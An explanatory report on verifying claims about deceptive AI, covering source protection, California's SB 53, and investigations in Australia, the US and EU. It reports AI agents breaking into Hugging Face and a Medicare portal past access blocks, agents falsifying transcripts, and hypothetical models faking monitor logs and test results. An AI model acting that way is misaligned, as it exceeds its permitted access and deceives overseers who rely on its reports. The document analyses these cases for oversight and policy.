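Anonymous sources have good reason to leave out the facts readers most want, because those facts can identify them. If only eight people at a company saw a test's results, an article that gives the exact rate of deception narrows the suspects to eight. Quoting a transcript that only three of them opened leaves three, and the company's access records may show when each one opened it.

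OpenAI has reportedly automated this kind of search. AIWI, summarising a February 2026 article in The Information, describes a custom version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. Security staff gave it news articles, and it compared the text with internal communications to identify who had access to the leaked information.

This account has the same weakness as the Axios claims. It comes from a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, although AIWI presents it as an established fact. OpenAI's security records could confirm it, but outsiders do not have them. Even without confirmation, potential sources who believe the account may decide to say less.

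Such a search can also lead a company to accuse the wrong person, because access to a document does not prove that someone leaked it. If a reporter combines facts from several sources, the few employees with access to all of those facts may not have leaked any of them.

The details that would help readers check a cover story do not all carry the same risk:

| Detail | What it would let readers do | Risk to the source |
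|---|---|---|
| Which company trained the model | See whether the claim applies to one developer or both | Low |
| Whether testers told the model to evade a monitor | Separate ability from tendency | Usually low |
| How many sources read the reasoning themselves | Separate observation from hearsay | Low, unless very few people had access |
| The model's internal name | Compare the claim with a later system card or incident report | Depends on how many staff know of the model |
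| The test, its date and the rate | Compare the result with published tests | High |
| A passage from the chain of thought | Judge whether it really is a cover story | Very high |

Mills could probably have supplied the first three without identifying anyone, if her sources knew the answers. Those answers would not have proved the claim, but readers could have used them to rule out some innocent explanations.

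A reporter can also check details without printing them. She can read a transcript in the source's presence and tell readers she did, or ask an independent researcher whether the transcript supports the source's interpretation.

Asking the developer a precise question is riskier. If a reporter asks whether a particular model wrote a cover story in a particular test, a general statement about safety is not an adequate reply. But before anything is published, the company also learns from the question which test leaked.

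## California's law on incident reports and whistleblowers

An insider who tells a reporter about a deceptive model usually has to leave out details that would identify them. A law can provide a way for the company or the insider to give those details to officials who keep them secret. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires AI developers to report certain incidents to the state and protects some employees who raise concerns.

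The act follows the "trust but verify" principle from the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the act, explains that the act lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise. In return, they must disclose evidence that government bodies can check.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

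SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has to report any "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
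- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, under conditions discussed below.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

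Of the four clauses, only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm, so it is the most likely to give the state early evidence of deceptive AI. But it applies only if all of its conditions are met at once.

The act does not define "deceptive techniques." Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that deception is hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended.

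The clause covers only deception against the developer. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. The clause would not cover this because the maintainer did not work for Anthropic. It also would not cover a model that gives a customer invented revenue figures.

The clause covers deception only when a model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that tells its developer's engineers that untested code works has deceived the developer, but the incident falls outside the clause unless the lie helps the model get past a safeguard or a monitor.

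The act's reporting rules exclude deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. This leaves out much of the published evidence, including OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when told to. The exclusion is sensible, because a company that had to report every successful test of this kind might run fewer of them. It covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour, so it would not apply if a model unexpectedly deceived its monitors during a mathematics test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, omitted this limit when it described the rules as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation".

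The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning that one of the very large harms has become materially more likely. The act gives no baseline for comparison or way to measure the increase.

### Two invented examples and a real attack

Suppose a developer uses a frontier model to maintain its security software. During ordinary work, the model starts copies of itself on outside servers and feeds false records to the monitor to hide them. The copies break into the control systems of several power stations, but staff shut them down before they do any damage. The developer would have to report the incident even though nobody was hurt.

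Now suppose the same model is fixing the company's billing software. It skips some tests and alters the monitor's log so that they appear to have run. The model has deceived the developer during ordinary work to defeat monitoring, and researchers would want to know about it. But it is hard to see how skipped billing tests demonstrate a greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage, so the developer could choose not to report the incident.

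The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify:

| Condition | Power station example | Billing example | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for agents that falsified their transcripts |
| Aimed at controls or monitoring | Yes | Yes | Arguable: the agents wanted to fool a check on their answers |
| Outside a test designed to bring it out | Yes | Yes | Probably: the test was for hacking, not for deceiving OpenAI |
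| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Disputed |

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They found it uncertain whether each condition was met, and thought the last would be the hardest to meet because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. The attack showed a greater ability to hack without supervision, but most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what agents do.

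The other side also has a reasonable argument. The act's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the OpenAI agents did both. The clause requires evidence of increased risk, so the small amount of damage does not rule the attack out. Someone making this argument would still have to show that the attack made a disaster as large as the act's definition requires more likely.

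Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days after the hearing. That evidence strengthens the case on deception but does little to resolve the dispute over catastrophic risk.

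Arnold and Llerena think SB 53 puts judgment and reporting in the wrong order. Officials often need a detailed account of an incident to judge whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has grown, but under the act the company has to reach those conclusions before it has to send the state a report. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for reporting and add others, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes the attack would have fallen under SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

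### Reports, deadlines and secrecy

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. The report need not include transcripts or raw chains of thought, so an official could learn that a model had deceived its developer without receiving the evidence needed to check the developer's interpretation.

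Because the deadline runs from discovery, slow monitoring also delays the report. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. If the attack had qualified, the company would have had until 4 August to file, more than three weeks after the break-in began.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a web page for these reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to a portal for confidential submissions. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

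A large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and, when it releases a model, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries could cover unreleased models like GPT-6.1 Astra.

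The public cannot use a records request to obtain incident reports, assessments of internal use or reports from protected employees. The state may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even lawmakers may receive versions with alleged trade secrets removed.

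Developers may also redact the documents they publish under the act. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions resemble METR's redaction statements, except that the company itself writes them. An investigator who later obtains the full text could check the description against it.

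By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public register of agency reports, lists the same due date and has space for a link to the summary. The attorney general must produce a separate annual summary of employees' reports, starting on the same date.

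Both summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers probably cannot match an entry to a model or to an anonymous account in the press. Even a total of zero would be hard to interpret, because there might have been no serious deception, the companies might have failed to notice it, or they might have decided that what they saw did not demonstrate catastrophic risk.

### Doubts about compliance

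The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Violations include failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own safety framework, and making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged violations involving OpenAI's framework. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for models with high cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). In September it said that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

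These allegations are easier to check than a claim about a hidden incident, because anyone can compare a published framework with a system card and look for a missing assessment. To find a missing incident report, an outsider would need to know that the incident happened, whether it met the law's definition and whether the state had received a confidential filing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

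Two weeks after that hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards". Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

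### Which whistleblowers the act protects

SB 53's own whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for deception would probably qualify, but an engineer who sees a strange transcript while fixing a database might not.

A covered employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. The employee does not have to be right. But "catastrophic risk" means almost the same here as in the incident definition, so someone who sees a model write a cover story may not be protected on that ground alone.

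The second ground may be more useful. A company might state in a system card that a model has never evaded monitoring, when a covered employee has seen it do so in a way that bears on catastrophic risk. The statement could be materially misleading, which the act forbids unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The employee could then report the statement even if the episode itself was not a critical safety incident.

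Protected disclosures can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate against the employee, and it may not use a contract or policy to prevent such disclosures. Many sources of evidence about deceptive AI are in a weaker position:

| Person or disclosure | Position under SB 53 |
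|---|---|
| Employee without responsibility for critical safety risks | Not covered by the special rules, but can report violations under California's general whistleblower law |
| Contractor | Not covered |
| Former employee | Not named in the definition |
| Outside evaluator | Not covered, though anyone can report an incident through the state's portal |
| Employee who talks to a journalist | The press is not among the protected recipients |
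| Employee who talks to an outside evaluator | Evaluators are not among the protected recipients |

The last row matters because OpenAI cited contacts with an outside safety organisation among its reasons for dismissing three researchers in October. An evaluator that used the portal would also have no special protection if a developer then accused it of breaching a confidentiality agreement.

The law's protections are stronger once a covered employee has disclosed something to the right person. In court, the employee has to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That would help in disputes where a developer says it dismissed an employee for mishandling information and the employee suspects retaliation. The court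 can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the act's secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but thought the protections fell short overall.

### Channels inside the companies

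Large developers must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The standard for these reports is lower, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

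Directors could learn of a concealed failure from an internal report when they would otherwise see only a finished system card. The report would give outsiders no evidence unless the company or the employee then reported the matter outside the company.

Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, but the act does not require them to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy. Unless a company publishes its policy, outsiders cannot tell whether its reporting channel also accepts reports from contractors, or whether staff may report deceptive behaviour that falls short of catastrophe.

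OpenAI's own framework for misalignment reports is broader in one respect, since employees do not have to show a catastrophic risk. But it does not replace legal protection, because OpenAI can change it.

### Proposals to widen the act

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from state officials and a panel of four experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, require reports of more kinds of incident, and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

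Under the shorter deadline, the state would get a warning sooner, but perhaps with little information about deception. METR did not learn that agents had falsified their transcripts until its third visit to OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company file a simple notice when urgent work on the incident would delay a full report, and send the details afterwards. They also want officials to have powers to investigate, because nobody can list in advance every record that will matter.

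The proposals for auditors may do more to make reports checkable. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would need sufficient access to models and would give state regulators unredacted findings. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

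The recommendations are not binding, and the Legislature would have to approve them. More reporting would also take up companies' time, and badly designed duties could discourage them from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena note that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments to remove this incentive.

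### Other laws and a possible federal override

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Deception that SB 53 doesn't cover because it lacks catastrophic risk would therefore probably fall outside those laws too. The European Union's whistleblower rules depend instead on whether someone reports a breach of its AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create federal protection specifically for whistleblowers in the AI industry.

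| Law | Status | Whistleblower protection | Relevance to deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Developers report qualifying deception within 15 days |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Protection for reports of AI Act breaches applies from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff; disclosures to the press under limited conditions | The EU's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports of breaches |
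| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No whistleblower section of its own | Same incident definition, with a 72-hour deadline |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | Would cover employees and independent contractors | Would protect reports of serious dangers even where no law forbids the conduct |

The federal bill would come closest to protecting an insider when the company has broken no law but its model deceives its monitors. The danger would still have to be substantial and specific, so a minor lie about a failed test might not qualify.

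Federal law could also remove state reporting duties. A leaked federal draft would reportedly override them, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 already lets developers comply by following federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent, even if those reports never go to the state. If federal law overrode the state duties without equivalent rules of its own, developers could choose whether to tell any American authority that a model had deceived them.

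## Government investigations in Australia, the United States and the European Union

A reporting law gives officials what a company decides to put in its report. Investigators can ask for more, and some can punish a company that refuses. In the second half of 2026, authorities in Australia, the United States and the European Union questioned AI developers. The Australian case produced the most public evidence. It concerned an OpenAI agent that broke into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

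### The break-in at the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age.

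Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that anyone could request aggregate figures from part of that service without logging in. But the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. This description comes from OpenAI, which said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access.

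OpenAI discovered the break-in in August while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email.

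Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September that the agent had written files to an internal server as well as reading them. OpenAI's public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown called the claim that the agent wrote files the least independently supported part of the story.

But OpenAI had already privately conceded most of that claim in an email to Services Australia that described the test file. ABC News in Australia later obtained the email. The public statement was accurate but incomplete, and it led careful readers to doubt something the company had told the government two weeks earlier. It is still unclear whether the agent wrote anything besides the test file.

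### What Parliament learned and what stayed private

The Australian Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The committee had little chance of forcing Altman to attend, because an Australian summons is hard to enforce in California.

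Kwon apologised in an opening statement and said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Every Australian inquiry into the breach therefore began with evidence that OpenAI had volunteered.

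Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He said the company would now notify people even when it had only partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

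According to evidence given at the hearing, OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia.

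Both companies described searches of their own records, which the committee could not repeat. OpenAI uses its models to help with its review, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst suggests that a search done this way may find break-ins more reliably than concealment. An intrusion leaves commands that a search can look for, but a misleading explanation may look like any other text.

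Some of the evidence went only to officials. In its email, OpenAI offered Services Australia's security staff a briefing and "supporting evidence". The government also ordered a rapid review, which the prime minister's department carried out with several agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and the AI Safety Institute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but withheld the report and its findings. The public therefore has not seen what the reviewers concluded about the agent.

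One recommendation is that the government consider requiring time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is legal protection for AI developers and others who promptly disclose incidents or near misses. A third is that officials consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. Jose reported for Reuters, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Parliament they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion. The government plans to introduce legislation and a new AI regulator in 2027.

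The Australian Federal Police did not use their own powers to gather evidence. They told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They document OpenAI's delays and show government staff worrying that the company would announce the breach before they were ready. The messages are good evidence of how the company and the government behaved, because they were written at the time and not for publication. They are much less useful for working out why the agent acted as it did.

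### Did the agent deceive anyone?

The public evidence indicates that the Medicare incident involved unauthorised access, but it does not demonstrate deception. According to the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* entry, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. An agent can do both without misleading any person or monitor.

The Medicare server treated the agent's instructions as legitimate, but it was not monitoring the agent or grading its work. Chen and colleagues allow software to be the receiver of a deceptive signal, so the agent could be said to have fooled the server. However, if sending a command that a badly designed server will run counts as deception, so does most hacking, and a count of deceptive acts would be a poor measure of whether models mislead the people in charge of them.

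Four kinds of record could change this assessment:

- **The agent's final answer.** If it presented figures from internal files as public statistics, it misled whoever was meant to read the answer. An accurate account of how it got them would count against deception.
- **The raw chain of thought.** This might contain a plan to disguise the requests as ordinary traffic or to keep the break-in from OpenAI's monitors.
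- **The server's logs.** They could show whether the agent used a false identity or tried to remove its traces. Services Australia could check them without relying on OpenAI, provided it still had records from June.
- **OpenAI's monitoring records.** These could show whether any monitor examined the run when it happened, and whether the agent did anything to influence the result.

OpenAI's failure to notice the break-in for almost two months is weak evidence of concealment. Its later review covered billions of runs, so the company may have missed this one because nobody was looking for it. Kwon told the committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", but an unsophisticated hack can still end in a false report to the user.

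### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts by the companies and potential harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

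Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The company does not have to intend to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

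These rules apply to companies, not models. Suppose a model tells a customer that it has tested some code when it has not. The FTC would ask what the developer had promised about the model, not whether the model meant to mislead. If the developer had advertised the model's reports as truthful when its own tests showed they were often false, the advertisement could be a deceptive practice. Those tests would also be evidence about the model, so the FTC may collect a good deal of material on deceptive AI while investigating a developer's claims.

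On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. These demands can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to comply.

The FTC confirmed the subpoenas and declined to say more. What is publicly known about the investigation's scope comes mainly from Axios, which cited an anonymous person familiar with the matter. Axios reported that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* relay Axios's report that the agency plans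 to question senior executives.

Most of what the FTC receives will probably stay secret. The FTC Act restricts who may see material that a company is compelled to hand over and exempts it from public records requests. One reason is that investigators can demand trade secrets, and companies would resist much harder if competitors could read them. Another is that an investigation may find no violation, and publishing its files would expose a company to accusations the agency never made.

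The FTC can still give the material to congressional committees and use it in a formal case. If a company asks the agency to cancel or narrow a demand, the request and the agency's decision normally go on the public record, minus any confidential passages. A company that wants to keep the scope of the investigation private therefore has a reason not to contest the demand.

A separate power in section 6(b) of the act lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone. In January 2024 the FTC used it to order OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to answer questions about their partnerships within 45 days, and its staff published a report about a year later. A similar study of how models deceive users and monitors could give the public an overall account without publishing individual transcripts, but the present investigation concerns possible violations.

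### Congress

On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee announced that they had written to Altman to request a briefing on the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation of OpenAI over the same attack, Axios reported.

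A company does not have to answer a letter requesting a briefing, and it can give the briefing in private. Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. They can publish most of what they obtain, which makes their investigations more useful than the FTC's to readers who want to see the evidence. But members of Congress also choose what to publish, and they may prefer a striking passage to a representative one.

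After Axios reported on cover stories in November, Representative Greg Casar wanted Americans to hear directly from the employees, but there appears to have been no public hearing with them by early December.

The Senate may return to the subject in 2027. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of its homeland security committee, said on 18 November that the committee would hold an early hearing on the dangers AI poses to domestic security and essential infrastructure. The hearing could cover deception by models, although her statement did not single it out.

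Congress can also have its own investigators produce evidence. At Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack.

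The GAO tested for dangerous help, not deception, but its method is relevant to both. It used released products, so it needed no subpoena or agreement, and the companies could not choose which conversations it saw. It withheld its prompts and methods, and its detailed findings do not name the platforms. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, about half a year after the tests.

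### The European Commission's information requests

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2026, and it sent developers its first binding requests for information that month.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation the act obliges it to keep, along with any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. For the most capable models, that documentation has to cover test results and adversarial testing, where evidence of deception is likely to appear. A request has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

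If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The FTC is not known to have used any power that gives it this much access to a model. A company that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

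The act applies less clearly to internal models. Its duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models on the EU market, so a developer could argue that a request does not cover records about a model it never released. The Commission could reply that those records are relevant to a released model from the same family. The outcome of a dispute over GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, might depend on how much it shared with GPT-6 Astra.

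Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. EU law gives the public a right to request documents from the Commission. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The requests are not known to have led to any published finding about deceptive AI by early December.

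### How the three compare

| | Australia | FTC | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Little used: OpenAI reported the breach and sent a witness voluntarily | Subpoenas for documents, answers and sworn testimony | Binding requests, access to models, and fines |
| Technical competence | Cyber and AI specialists took part in the review; politicians ran the hearing | Experienced in consumer protection and data security | Can appoint experts to test models |
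| Speed | Hearing after 26 days, recommendations after two months | Opened in summer, subpoenas in October | Requests from August |
| Publication | Testimony, recommendations and correspondence, but not the review's findings | Confirmation of the probe and the subpoenas | No known findings by early December |

The times for Australia are counted from OpenAI's email of 10 September. Australia was quick partly because OpenAI had already found and described the breach. The FTC and the Commission have to work through records about many possible incidents and may have to defend their conclusions in court.

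In principle, a company has less freedom to choose which evidence to disclose when disclosure is compelled, because it can be penalized for withholding an embarrassing transcript from a subpoena but usually not for leaving it out of a blog post. These cases do not yet test that principle, because no public document shows what OpenAI or Anthropic gave the FTC or what any developer gave the Commission. They do support the worry that outsiders may see compelled evidence late or never.

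Even when investigators can compel a company to produce documents, they do not entirely avoid selection, because the company still searches its own records. An honest search can miss most of what matters, as OpenAI's first selection of Hugging Face transcripts for METR did. Investigators who ask for "documents about safety incidents" may receive everything the company classed as an incident and none of the runs in which a model misreported its work. They would do better to also ask for a random sample of runs, including the raw reasoning.

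Formal cases offer the best chance of making some of this material public. A complaint has to allege facts, and a court may let the public see evidence that an agency could not release by itself. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal such evidence about the agents' cyberattacks. But companies often settle before trial, and the transcripts may then stay in the agency's files.

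## How much an uncheckable report should count

Government investigators may eventually publish some of the material that companies have given them. Until then, readers have to decide how far to believe reports they cannot check, such as a reassuring system card or an unnamed source's description of a cover story. A standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier a report is if a claim is true than if it is false:

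likelihood ratio = probability of the report if the claim is true / probability of the report if the claim is false

A ratio above 1 should make a reader more confident in the claim, and a ratio below 1 less confident. If a source would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the reader's confidence, however sincere the source.

### A worked example

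The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model deceives its overseers. The developer then reports that it tested the model and found no deception. The reader guesses there is a 95% chance that the developer would publish this report if the model is honest. If the model is deceptive, the reader puts the chance at 60%, because the tests might miss the deception or the developer might leave out the bad results.

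To combine these guesses, the reader converts 30% into odds (0.3/0.7, or 0.43) and multiplies by the likelihood ratio (0.6/0.95, or 0.63). The new odds are 0.27, which is a probability of about 21%. Counting gives the same answer. If 300 of 1,000 such models deceive, developers reassure the public about 180 of them and 665 of the other 700, so 180 of the 845 reassuring reports, or about 21%, are about deceptive models.

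| Report (invented numbers) | Probability if the model deceives | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deception, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds no deception | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |
| Reviewer with full access finds no deception | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 8% |
| Developer admits deception | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% |

If a reviewer with full access and the developer reach the same verdict, the reviewer's counts for more because the reviewer would be less likely to miss deception or leave it out of the report.

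The admission has the largest effect because a developer rarely confesses to deception that did not happen. But this effect depends heavily on the 0.05, the smallest number in the table. If the developer gained something by appearing candid, or counted ordinary errors as deception, the correct figure might be 0.1. The ratio would then fall to 4 and the final probability to 63%.

A reader's conclusion also depends on where they started. Someone who began at 60% would still be at 49% after the developer's reassurance, so two people can agree on how much a report should count and still disagree about the model.

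Multiplying the ratios for the two reassuring reports leads to 5%, which is correct only if the reports would go wrong independently. If the reviewer worked from transcripts the developer had selected, one missing transcript could make both reports wrong, just as several anonymous sources can amount to fewer independent ones if they relied on the same misread test.

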